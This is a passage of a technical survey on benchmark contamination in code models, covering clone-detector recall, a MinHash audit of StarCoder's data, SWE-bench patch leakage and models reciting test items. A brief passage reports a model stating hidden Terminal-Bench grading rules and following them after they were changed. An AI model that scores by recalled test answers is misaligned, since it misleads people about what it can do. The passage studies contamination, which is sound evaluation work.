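Studies of clone detectors show the same problem on a larger scale. SourcererCC, the detector used for the *DéjàVu* counts, leaves names as they are. *SourcererCC* (Sajnani, Saini and colleagues, 2015) reports that three experts read 390 of the detector's matches and judged 355 to be real clones, a precision of 91%. The paper also cites two earlier studies that measured a precision between 60% and 72% for CCFinder, which normalizes names, and it attributes the low precision of such tools to normalization. These numbers come from different samples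 and judges, so the gap is only approximate.

An auditor can check normalized matches by reading the original code, but this won't distinguish a short solution copied with every name changed from one written independently. Length is better evidence of copying, since two programmers are unlikely to write sixty lines with exactly the same structure by chance.

### Recall by clone type

Sajnani and colleagues ran two tests to measure how many clones of each type SourcererCC finds. The tool reports two functions as clones if their shared tokens make up at least 70% of the longer function.

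In the first test, a program took 250 real functions in each of three languages (Java, C and C#). It applied 15 editing rules separately to each function, making one small edit each time, and inserted each edited copy at ten random places in another project. This gave 37,500 artificial clones per language. SourcererCC found all the type 1, 2 and 3 clones in all three languages.

The second test used BigCloneBench, a set of about 8 million clone pairs that people have checked by hand, from 25,000 Java projects. Its builders graded type 3 clones by how similar they remain after normalization of names and layout. Other researchers have tested their own detectors on the same benchmark:

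- *Multi-threshold token-based code clone detection* (2020) tested CloneWorks, another tool that compares bags of tokens, first with a single cut-off of 77% and then with a curve of cut-offs for different fragment lengths.
- *LVMapper* (2019) tested a detector that borrows its method from the alignment of DNA sequences.

Sajnani and colleagues also tested NiCad, which normalizes names and layout. The results show the percentage of known clones that each tool found:

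| Detector | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3, at least 90% similar | Type 3, 70–90% similar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SourcererCC | 100 | 98 | 93 | 61 |
| CloneWorks, one cut-off | 99.5 | 94.9 | 90.1 | 37.5 |
| CloneWorks, curve | 99.5 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 59.6 |
| LVMapper | About 100 | About 100 | About 100 | 81 |
| NiCad | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 |

Below 70% similarity almost nothing is left. SourcererCC found 5% of the clones between 50% and 70%, and NiCad found 1%.

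SourcererCC found 61% of these clones overall, but 86% when both functions came from the same project and only 48% when they came from different projects. Sajnani and colleagues think the gap arises because programmers on different projects use different names. A leaked test item is nearly always in someone else's project, so 48% is the better guide for an audit.

The reassuring figures for type 2 clones probably don't carry over to MinHash with longer shingles. SourcererCC compares single tokens, and its cut-off still allows a match when 30 tokens in 100 have been replaced. With five-token shingles and a Jaccard cut-off of 0.7, the limit is about three. The type 2 clones in the benchmark may also differ in only one or two names, whereas someone disguising a copy can change every name.

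BigCloneBench is also limited as a guide to leakage because it collects functions that do the same job, so a pair in the 70–90% group may be two people's independent solutions. Missing such a pair is an error in clone detection but not in a search for copied test items.

### Planting altered copies

A more direct way to measure an audit's recall is to plant altered copies of benchmark items in the corpus and count how many the search finds. An auditor might take all 164 HumanEval solutions and make four versions of each: one reformatted, one with every variable renamed, one with three added statements, and one with all three changes. The auditor pastes each version into a randomly chosen file in a scratch copy of the corpus, records where it went, and runs the same search as in the real audit, including any manual review of matches. The share found in each group is the recall for that kind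 of change.

With 164 copies in a group, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. If the search finds none of the 164, its true recall for that kind of copy is probably below 2%.

Unaltered copies are also worth including, to check that the search works at all. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* did this after scanning 736,803 training texts for test items. Items reinserted unchanged had a containment of 1, and items with 20% of the text cut off had at least 0.70 in every test set. Cutting off the end of a text is a very mild change, since it leaves every remaining shingle intact. The test therefore doesn't show how the scan would handle renamed or reworded copies.

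The auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as a copy. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) tested MinHash with LSH on medical notes, using near-duplicates made by changing 10% of the words at random. It defined true pairs as those above a chosen Jaccard similarity (J). This measures how many of those pairs the banding misses, but not how many altered copies fall below the cut-off. With five-word shingles, a copy with 10% of its words changed keeps about 59% of its shingles, which gives a J of about 0.42. At a cut-off of 0.7, the test would count rejecting this copy as correct. The recall reported in *CMASS*, 99.81% at J = 0.7 with 73 bands of seven values, likewise applies to pairs with a given similarity, not to altered copies in general.

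Software engineering researchers have long tested clone detectors by planting clones in code. *Smelling out Code Clones* (2015) recounts a 2002 experiment in which researchers hid 50 clones of types 1 to 3 in real projects, and the detectors found 43. It also repeats the main objection to this method, that artificial clones may not resemble the ones programmers make. Svajlenko and Roy have tested ten detectors on both planted and real clones to show how the two kinds of test differ.

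SourcererCC found every planted type 3 clone, but only 61% of real type 3 clones that were between 70% and 90% similar. Each planted clone had only one edit, in a function of at least 15 lines. An audit that plants copies with a single edit will probably overestimate its recall on real copies too.

An auditor can make more demanding copies by combining many small changes. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) provide 51 rules for rewriting code without changing what it does, such as renaming a variable, turning `a<b` into `b>a`, or turning `a+=b` into `a=a+b`. They applied all the rules together to clone pairs and tested detectors that use tokens, syntax trees or program graphs. Of the 25 combinations of detector and dataset that started with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 90%, 21 lost at least ten points.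 More edits didn't always cause larger losses, so it's better to test several kinds of change than to add more of one kind. Some rules don't work in every language. Python, for example, has no `a++` to expand.

An auditor who knows the recall for each kind of change still can't work out how many items leaked, because nobody knows how the people who copied the benchmark altered it. Suppose an audit of HumanEval finds eight leaked items, and recall on planted copies is 80% for reformatted solutions and 5% for solutions with renamed variables. The estimate is about ten leaked items if everyone who copied the benchmark only reformatted it, but 160, nearly the whole benchmark, if they all renamed the variables.

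Having many copies makes an item easier to find only if the copies differ. With a recall of 5% per copy, a search has an 87% chance of finding at least one of forty independently altered copies of a solution. If the forty are forks of one renamed file, they all have the same signature, so the search finds either all of them or none.

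## An audit of 83 benchmarks with MinHash

Zhou and colleagues used MinHash to search a real model's training data for items from 83 benchmarks, then had people read every match. Their audit is good evidence of how many MinHash matches are real copies, but much weaker evidence of how much leakage there is, because nobody read the pairs that MinHash didn't flag.

### The search

They chose StarCoder, a model that BigCode released in 2023, because its training data is public and other developers had built several models on it. The data consists of 305 million files in 86 programming languages, of which Zhou and colleagues searched those in Python, Java and C/C++:

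| Language | Benchmarks | Benchmark items | Training files | Possible pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 36 | 46,000 | 12 million | 552 billion |
| Java | 27 | 42,000 | 20 million | 840 billion |
| C/C++ | 20 | 21,000 | 14 million | 294 billion |

The program made far fewer comparisons than the roughly 1.7 trillion that Zhou and colleagues report, because LSH skips nearly all pairs. Their total equals the number of items times the number of files, so the program compared each item with whole files. An unchanged copy of an item inside a much longer file therefore could not reach the cut-off.

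The program was BigCode's own deduplication script, with two-token shingles and a similarity cut-off of 0.7. It flagged 6,691 pairs. Two annotators labelled each pair on a four-point scale from unrelated to exact copy, and a third settled their disagreements. On the simpler question of whether a pair was a duplicate, their Cohen's kappa was 0.96. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

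The annotators confirmed 1,950 pairs (29%) as identical or equivalent in meaning. An item counted as leaked if at least one of its pairs was a duplicate. The high kappa shows that the annotators applied the same standard, but they judged only how similar the code was and not where it came from.

### How many items leaked

These are some of the results, with the leaked share calculated from the counts:

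| Benchmark | Items | Pairs flagged | Pairs confirmed | Precision | Items leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 84 | 84 | 100% | 40 (100%) |
| BigCloneBench | 912 | 667 | 513 | 77% | 508 (55.7%) |
| BugsInPy | 501 | 322 | 56 | 17% | 55 (11.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 59 | 53 | 90% | 53 (10.6%) |
| SWE-bench | 2,520 | 2,175 | 221 | 10% | 220 (8.7%) |
| EvoCodeBench | 275 | 21 | 18 | 86% | 18 (6.5%) |
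| HumanEval | 164 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 3 (1.8%) |
| APPS | 10,000 | 240 | 193 | 80% | 108 (1.1%) |
| MBPP | 974 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 (0.4%) |
| CodeReview-java | 2,210 | 1,330 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

(BugsInPy collects real bugs from Python projects, SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked, and EvoCodeBench takes its tasks from real repositories. CodeReview-java tests automated code review.)

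The average share of leaked items was 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C/C++. Zhou and colleagues conclude that leakage is generally minimal, with some serious exceptions.

These averages give every benchmark the same weight. QuixBugs has only 40 items but contributes 2.8 of the 4.8 percentage points for Python, and BigCloneBench contributes 2.1 of the 2.8 points for Java. If every item is weighted equally instead, the leakage rate is 1.4% (1,531 of about 109,000 items).

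The Python average also contains an error. Zhou and colleagues report a leakage ratio of 10.8% for APPS, but 108 leaked problems out of 10,000 is 1.1%. The reported ratio would be right for 1,000 problems, but they give the size of APPS as 10,000, and their total of 46,000 Python items only adds up with that number.

Correcting the ratio lowers the Python average to 4.5% but nearly halves the average for the 33 code-generation benchmarks, from 0.62% to 0.32%. It also removes APPS from the ten benchmarks with the highest leakage, the group Zhou and colleagues examined to find out why items leak. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the 108 problems as known leaks for testing a detector.

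### Why most matches were false

Precision ranged from 0% to 100% across benchmarks, so the overall figure of 29% is a poor estimate for any one benchmark. SWE-bench, CodeReview-java and a newer version of CodeReview-java produced 3,741 of the 4,741 false matches. Among the other benchmarks, 63% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates.

Precision was also much higher for items than for pairs. About 2% of the items, or roughly 2,200, had at least one flagged pair, and 1,531 of those had leaked, a precision of about 70%. Because the 2% is rounded, the true precision could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The difference between items and pairs suggests that a fairly small number of items each matched many unrelated files.

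The two-token shingles probably contributed, because a short Java class may consist largely of pairs such as `public class` and `return this`, which occur in many other classes.

An auditor can't estimate precision on one benchmark and apply it to another, or even to the rest of the same benchmark. In SWE-bench Verified, 53 of 59 flagged pairs were real duplicates. At that rate, the full SWE-bench would have had almost 2,000 real duplicates, but the annotators confirmed only 221.

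### Where the copies came from

Zhou and colleagues name four causes of high leakage:

- **The benchmark itself was in the training data.** StarCoder's corpus included a GitHub copy of the whole QuixBugs repository.
- **The benchmark and the corpus drew on the same projects.** Six of the projects behind BugsInPy were in the corpus. For BigCloneBench, 504 of the 508 leaked items matched files in a single repository.
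- **The benchmark took problems from coding sites.** The APPS matches came from, among others, 36 repositories with "leetcode" in their names.
- **The benchmark and the corpus shared another source, such as GitHub issues.** This is their explanation for SWE-bench.

The last explanation doesn't fit the search very well. StarCoder did train on GitHub issues, but the audit compared SWE-bench only with Python files, so the matches must have come from project code. These matches alone don't show whether the training data included the answers to SWE-bench tasks.

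Three repositories accounted for 830 of the 1,950 confirmed pairs: the one that matched BigCloneBench, the copy of QuixBugs, and one called `log-aware-clone-detection`. Zhou and colleagues suggest that model developers exclude repositories named after benchmarks or coding sites. This check is easy to run and works even when a solution sits in a long file or someone has changed every variable name. But it would also remove plenty of harmless code and miss copies in repositories with unrelated names, such as `my-homework`.

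The list of causes partly reflects the search method. Comparing whole files favours repositories with one solution per file, so tutorials that put many solutions in one file would not appear in the list.

### Is leakage really minimal?

The leakage ratios are best read as minimums for text that resembles a test item, since an item could be counted as leaked only if MinHash flagged it first. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed some leaked items. Planting altered copies of test items or reading some pairs just below the cut-off would help estimate recall. Labelling a random sample of unflagged pairs wouldn't help much, because real duplicates would be extremely rare among 1.7 trillion pairs.

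The audit found three HumanEval items and four MBPP items that an earlier cleaning had missed. *StarCoder* (2023) reports that BigCode had removed files containing docstrings or solutions from the two benchmarks. Decontamination removed 558 Python files, more than for any other language. *Magicoder* (2023), which describes a dataset generated from the published corpus, credits that corpus with "rigorous data decontamination". The cleaning may have missed the seven items because its string search, unlike the later one for StarCoder2, did not ignore whitespace.

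The cleaning was less thorough for APPS because BigCode searched for its docstrings but not its solutions. This may be why the audit found 108 APPS problems, many of them in repositories of LeetCode answers.

Deduplication had also removed some copies, so the number of matches is a poor measure of how often people had copied an item on GitHub.

Some benchmarks show zero leakage because they are newer than the corpus, which contains code from 2015 to 2022. LiveCodeBench uses later contest problems, and researchers wrote ClassEval's tasks by hand in 2023. These benchmarks could hardly have leaked into StarCoder's data, but they still lower the average leakage rate. Newer training data could contain all of them.

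Another search of StarCoder's data shows that a negative result can depend on the tool. Zhao and colleagues checked eight benchmarks with Data Portraits, which takes n-grams from the corpus at intervals and stores their hashes in a Bloom filter. They saw no evidence of contamination in any of them, including EvoCodeBench, where Zhou and colleagues' annotators had confirmed 18 leaked items. Data Portraits looks for exact n-grams, so it may have missed copies with small edits.

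### Higher scores on leaked problems

To see whether leakage affected scores, Zhou and colleagues divided the APPS test problems into leaked and non-leaked groups and gave them to three sizes of StarCoder. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Model | Leaked, one attempt | Non-leaked, one attempt | Leaked, three attempts | Non-leaked, three attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarCoder-7B | 4.4% | 0.9% | 13.3% | 2.2% |
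| StarCoder-3B | 3.7% | 0.4% | 11.1% | 0.9% |
| StarCoder-1B | 3.7% | 0.3% | 11.1% | 0.9% |

The 7B model's one-attempt score was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems. But there were very few of them. If each model made three attempts per problem, the percentages fit a group of 45, of which the 7B model solved six and each smaller model five. (A group of 90 would also fit, but only half of APPS is in the test set, so 45 is more likely.)

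Six out of 45 is still too many to attribute to chance. At the non-leaked rate of 2.2%, the 7B model would have solved about one, and the chance of solving six or more would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the size of the gap is very uncertain, because the true three-attempt rate on such problems could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 27%, or about two to twelve times the non-leaked rate.

Including the 45 leaked problems among the 5,000 would raise the 7B model's overall one-attempt score only slightly, from 0.90% to about 0.93%.

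The gap might come entirely from difficulty rather than memorization, because the problems that people copy may be easier. APPS has introductory, interview and competition problems, and many of the leaked ones came from repositories of interview practice. Suppose a fifth of the test problems are easy, and a model that has memorized nothing solves 4.5% of those and none of the rest. Its overall score is 0.9%. If the leaked problems are all easy, it scores 4.5% on them, and the gap between those two scores is almost exactly the one that Zhou and colleagues found.

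The pattern of successes also fits memorization rather poorly. Each model made three attempts per problem, and its one-attempt rate on leaked problems was a third of its three-attempt rate, so no model solved any leaked problem more than once. A model that had memorized a solution would probably produce it more than once in three attempts. This is only weak evidence, because each model had just five or six successes.

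Comparing leaked and non-leaked problems of the same difficulty would be a fairer test, and controlling what leaks would be better still. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to find security flaws in C and C++ code, adding between 0% and 100% of the test set to the training data. The models' F1 scores rose almost in a straight line with the share of the test set leaked, which shows that leakage can raise scores considerably. But those models went through their training data ten times, far more exposure than StarCoder would get from one copy of a solution in 800 GB of code.

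### Looking for leaks without the training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so Zhou and colleagues also tested whether they could identify leaked items from a model's behaviour. They used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. One might expect a model to have low perplexity on items it was trained on.

They took 1,300 labelled items, half of them leaked, and ranked them by perplexity. Among the items with the lowest perplexity, typically 40–50% had leaked, so ranking by perplexity did no better than guessing.

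The test was harder than it looks because the annotators had labelled only items that MinHash flagged, so even items in the non-leaked half resembled something in the corpus. Many of the non-leaked items probably contained a lot of standard code, which a model predicts easily whether or not it has seen the item.

Perplexity also did badly in a more controlled test. In *SrDetection*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two models on half of a set of benchmark items, then tried to identify which items the models had seen. Perplexity with a fixed cut-off was right 50–51% of the time. They got better results by comparing each item with ten rewrites that changed its function names, variable names and test inputs. They counted an item as leaked if the original was easier for the model to predict than every rewrite. After one round of training, this method was right 75% of the time for one model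 and 70% for the other.

The weakness of this method is that original code may be easier to predict simply because its names are more natural. Before the test, Li and colleagues removed every item whose original was already the version easiest for the model to predict. They did this to exclude items the model had trained on, but it also excluded the cases most likely to cause false alarms.

Li and colleagues then applied the method to 15 public models without that safeguard. For StarCoder2-3B, it flagged 58% of BigCodeBench. Zhou and colleagues had found no leaks from that benchmark when they searched the first StarCoder's data. Li and colleagues suggest that their method can reveal leakage that a search for overlapping text misses. But most of these flags are probably false alarms, because StarCoder2 came out in February 2024, four months before BigCodeBench.

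Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier on several signals, including perplexity, similarity to the reference solution and the share of tests passed. It identified 65–69% of the 108 leaked APPS problems, but its precision was only 59–64%, so it also flagged around 40% of 108 other APPS problems. Zhao and colleagues rightly call the leakage status of those other problems unconfirmed, since Zhou and colleagues' search may have missed some copies. Differences in difficulty could affect this result too. If the leaked problems are easier, StarCoder will pass more of their tests, and the classifier may treat that as a sign of leakage.

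Evidence of leakage is much stronger when a model writes out test items that were not in its prompt. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four recent base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another HumanEval item as leaked only if the model reproduced both its full problem statement and its reference solution, ignoring differences in case and spacing.

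| Model | HumanEval items reproduced | MBPP items reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 96.3% | 9.2% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 73.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 9.1% | 0% |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 6.7% | 0% |

One model reproduced a typo from a HumanEval problem. These figures are minimums, because a model can train on an item without being able to recite it. Even so, all four HumanEval rates are well above the 1.8% that Zhou and colleagues found in StarCoder's cleaned data, so their figure is a poor guide to models trained on newer data.

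The researchers also recalculated each score with every reproduced item marked wrong. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%. The model might have solved some of the reproduced problems without having seen them, so the lower score may understate its ability. But only six of the 164 problems are not known to have leaked, so HumanEval can no longer measure how well that model programs.

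## Benchmarks built from whole repositories

Unlike HumanEval items, which are small self-contained programs, SWE-bench items come from a project's history. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each item combines an issue report, the project's code from before the fix, the patch that fixed the issue, and two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and passes after the fix, and the other checks that the fix hasn't broken anything else. The model gets only the issue report and the old code.

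Training on the patch or the tests gives away the answer, but training on the old code doesn't, since the model sees that code during the test anyway. A corpus of public code may contain the file from before the fix, from after it, or both, because forks and other copies preserve old versions.

### One file in two versions

Suppose a fix changes four isolated tokens in a file with 2,000 distinct five-token shingles. By the earlier formula for partly edited copies, the two versions share 1,980 shingles out of 2,020 distinct shingles across both, so their Jaccard similarity J is about 0.98. An auditor who searches for either version with a cut-off of 0.7 will match both. A match therefore shows that the corpus contains a version of the file, but not whether that version includes the fix.

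Searching for the patch alone fails in the opposite way. If the patch and the lines around it have 50 shingles, their similarity to the fixed file can't exceed 50/2,000, or 0.025. This may be the main reason Zhou and colleagues found only 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in StarCoder's data with MinHash. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) inspected The Stack v2 by hand and found 78.9% of the same benchmark's patches. The Stack v2 is larger and later, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a big gap.

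Deduplication will almost certainly group the two versions, and it may keep either. An auditor who searches the corpus from before deduplication may therefore find the fix in a file that the model was never trained on.

### Searching for the fix itself

One remedy is to check only the shingles that the fix changed. In the example, the fix adds 20 shingles and removes 20. A corpus file that contains all 20 added shingles and none of the removed ones almost certainly includes the fix.

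Many real fixes give the auditor less to work with. One SWE-bench Verified task, from the astronomy library Astropy, requires a single changed token:

```python
# before
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = 1
# after
cright[-right.shape[0]:, -right.shape[1]:] = right
```

Only five shingles distinguish the versions, such as `shape 1 right return np`, which continues into the next line. If a later commit changes that line, four of the five disappear. Some fixes only delete code, so they have no new line to search for, and the auditor has to look for the four shingles that span the point of deletion.

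Wu and colleagues measured how much the details of such a search matter. Their tool doesn't search the corpus. It takes the project's public history, finds the version that was current at the corpus's cut-off date, and checks whether the fix is still there. It first locates the function that the patch changed, then compares the lines using a model that scores similarity in meaning. If the result is unclear, it tries the later code in place of the patch and runs the benchmark's tests. They compared the results with the actual contents of The Stack v2, and then repeated the test with one part of the tool removed at a time:

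| Version of the check | Leaked patches found | Other patches wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 98% | 10% |
| Exact text only | 65% | 5% |
| Formatting and comments left in | 76% | 14% |
| Lines compared without locating the function | 93% | 29% |
| No test run for unclear cases | 89% | 9% |

(These results are for SWE-bench Verified.)

Exact matching misses fixes that programmers later rewrote. Skipping the location step causes false positives because a patch's lines often appear elsewhere in the same file by coincidence.

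An auditor can also search for the issue text. Issues are long enough to identify, and some corpora include GitHub discussions as well as code. But a match shows that the question leaked, not the answer, unless the discussion contains the answer too. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a manual review in which 32.67% of successful patches involved solutions that were already in the issue text or comments. In those cases, the issue may be as revealing as the patch. (Solutions in the issue text also reach the model during the test, whatever it trained on.)

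The tests are often better to search for than the patch. Developers usually add them in the same pull request (a proposed change to a project) as the fix, so finding them suggests that the corpus contains the fixed code. They also tend to be longer and more distinctive than a one-line change. However, a corpus builder may filter out test files, or deduplication may keep the new tests but discard the fixed source file.

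Leaked tests can help a model more than a leaked patch. In one task based on the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails, so a model that has seen the tests has a large advantage on tasks like this. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found that the tests in 35.5% of them enforce such unstated implementation details.

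### Comparing dates

If the maintainers merged a fix after the corpus builders collected their data, the merged version can't be in the corpus. This date check is quick and needs no text comparison, but it clears few SWE-bench items. Wu and colleagues note that most of the patches date from before 2023, while nearly all the leading models they studied have training cut-offs in 2024 or later.

A fix may become public months before its merge date, because contributors usually write it in a personal fork and then open a pull request. Corpus dates are also imprecise. If the corpus builders finished downloading in June but give August as the cut-off, the date check will wrongly flag a fix merged in July. A pretraining cut-off also doesn't cover data that developers add in later stages of training.

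An early date doesn't prove leakage, because later commits may have replaced the fix before anyone downloaded the project. Wu and colleagues therefore check whether the fix survived. Their method can miss leakage, however, because an older copy elsewhere may preserve a fix that the main project has since dropped. This was true of about 3% of the items in three Python benchmarks and 10–12% in three Java ones.

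Another option is to test models only on issues newer than their training data. *SWE-bench Goes Live* does this for repositories. But as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out, a newer benchmark also has different tasks. If a model scores lower on it, memorization is only one possible explanation.

### Filtering by repository and ancestry

Corpus builders can exclude every project that the benchmark uses instead of looking for each fix. For SWE-bench, that means excluding 12 repositories. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists 850 tasks from the web framework Django and 386 from the mathematics library SymPy, which together make up more than half of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks.

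The builders also have to exclude the forks. GitHub's fork labels miss copies that someone uploaded as new projects, though Spinellis and colleagues' list would catch some of those. Neither the labels nor the list would identify a project that merely contains Django. If a programmer commits an application along with a Python environment that has Django installed, the project includes Django's entire source code but shares no ancestor with Django.

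MinHash is useful for finding these embedded copies. The builders want to remove them all, so it doesn't matter which version of a file it matches. But a model trained without Django would probably be much worse at writing Django applications, and most developers won't accept that for the sake of one benchmark.

Checking whether a benchmark item's source repository is in the training data gives only an upper limit on the share of leaked items. All 12 SWE-bench Verified repositories are in The Stack v2, so an auditor who counted every item from them as leaked would report 100%, but only 78.9% of the patches are in the dataset.

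### Models with closed training data

These searches are impossible when a developer keeps the training data private. Perplexity did no better than guessing in Zhou and colleagues' audit, and many companies don't release the probabilities needed to compute it. The remaining evidence is the project's public history and the model's output.

BenchChecker first tests whether a model has seen a project at all. It shows the model the beginning of a piece of code and checks whether the model can supply the next word. It chooses words that are rare in other projects and hard to guess from the context, and gives more weight to the rarer ones. If a model guesses 10% of such words correctly in projects it has never seen, its chance of getting 12 or more out of 50 right by guessing is about 0.3%. By this test, every closed model that Wu and colleagues examined had trained on all the SWE-bench Verified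 projects.

That is unsurprising for such popular libraries, and it doesn't show which version a model saw. For the second step, Wu and colleagues assume that developers train a model on code from shortly before its cut-off, and count a fix as leaked if it was still in the project then. This leaves 128 of the 500 tasks as clean for Claude 3 and 174 for Claude 4. Claude 4 has more, presumably because more of the old fixes had been rewritten before its later cut-off. If its developer also used older downloads of the code, some of the fixes counted as clean were in the training data.

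Removing the flagged tasks lowered the scores of the top ten SWE-bench Verified submissions by 5–12% of their original values. Wu and colleagues emphasize a drop of over 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, but there are few such tasks. One submission that used Claude 4 Sonnet solved 14 of all 42 and 6 of the 25 that were not flagged, so solving two more would have brought it close to its original rate.

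### What models reproduced from SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. One reason was that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a guess that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, which OpenAI attributes to knowledge of Django's release notes. A corpus search for the patch would not have found that leak, because release notes describe a change in prose.

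OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, patch and tests, and up to 15 turns to vary its questions. After each turn, another model judged how much new information about the task the answer contained. For the strongest cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions, and people reviewed the published examples.

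All three models reproduced details of at least some tasks:

- **GPT-5.2** received an ID and part of an issue title, which said that Django shouldn't query the database when a username is missing. It named the right file and method and wrote the exact condition that the fix added, `if username is None or password is None`.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** received a description of a change to Astropy. It named the file and method and quoted the four lines of code that the fix had altered, along with the comment above them.
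- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only the ID of a Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It described the problem and wrote out the patch, including the new search pattern and the exact line numbers.

The Gemini example is the most convincing because the prompt contained no information about the bug. Django's source files don't contain SWE-bench IDs, so the model had probably trained on the benchmark or on a page about that pull request.

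The Claude example is weak evidence that the model trained on the fixed version of Astropy. The four lines it quoted were in the file before the fix, which deleted them, and the prompt had already described what the fix did. A model that had seen only the old version could have given the same answer, so even verbatim recall may not show which version a model trained on.

OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model could reproduce. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for four other models. People revealed each issue to a model a little at a time, without the code, and judged whether its answers contained specific details it hadn't been told. All four models gave such details on more than 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, and recalled details of the patch or tests on more than 18%.

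The 18% figure is better evidence than the higher one, which also counts naming the right file or function. A model can often guess those if it knows the project. *Cross-Context Verification* cites research in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions consistently (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. They didn't fall on tasks created after the models' release, which suggests that the disguise alone doesn't make tasks much harder. But the newer tasks may come from less famous projects, where familiarity helped the models less to begin with. The experiment shows that familiarity helps,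 but not how much of the benefit comes from familiarity with Django in general and how much from familiarity with its fixes.

Comparing a model's successful patch with the original is less informative. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes such a check on another set of repository tasks. The solutions were far from verbatim copies, but the paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination, since a model may remember how a fix works and write it differently. A model may also produce identical code without having seen the fix, because the issue has only one sensible solution.

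Knowledge of hidden tests is stronger evidence of leakage. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a study of Kimi K3.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests, which its predecessor never did. The model could have guessed some of these rules, but when the researchers changed a task to contradict one of them, it kept following the old rule.

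OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because no model it tested could reproduce any of the benchmark's patches in full from memory. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

### Cursor's codebase in Grok 4.5's training data

A private benchmark can still be compromised if the code it came from enters the training data. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, its first model since it acquired the coding-tool maker Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two companies had trained the model together. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's internal test. Cursor called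 the exact impact "unclear", left the test out of the launch results and removed the snapshot from the data for future models.

CursorBench draws its tasks from real coding sessions. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request an engineer gave an AI agent. The request becomes the task, and the committed code shows the result. A snapshot of the codebase taken after that commit therefore contains an answer, while an earlier one contains only the starting point. Cursor's disclosure gives neither the snapshot's date nor the number of tasks affected.

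Cursor still lists Grok 4.5 on the CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard, with an asterisk. At high effort, it and Anthropic's Opus 5 both scored 66.7%. On CursorBench 4.0, which introduced longer tasks, Cursor lists Grok 4.6 at 40.4% and Opus 5 at 44.7%, also at high effort. Grok trailed Opus 5 only on the newer version, which would fit a modest advantage from the leaked code on the older one, but both the tasks and the Grok model had changed.

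Cursor had the benchmark and at least part of the training data, so a MinHash search could have caught this accident before training. It would have matched thousands of files from the codebase, which is enough for a company to decide whether to leave a snapshot out. To find which tasks leaked, Cursor would have to check the snapshot for each commit's changes.

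## Training items that pose the same task in other words

MinHash can only find training items that share wording with a test item. One MBPP item asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and many programmers have written that function without seeing MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates, which pose the same task as a test item in other words. They found at least one for every MBPP test item and for about 76% of 468 Codeforces problems.

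Researchers disagree about whether to call these items leaks.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, and it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 350 million texts in total, made up of the benchmark items, all the data used to turn the Olmo 3 base model into an assistant, and a 1% sample of the base model's training data.

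For each benchmark item, the researchers took 100 texts from each of five datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, decide which were semantic duplicates. They needed this step because even among pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates.

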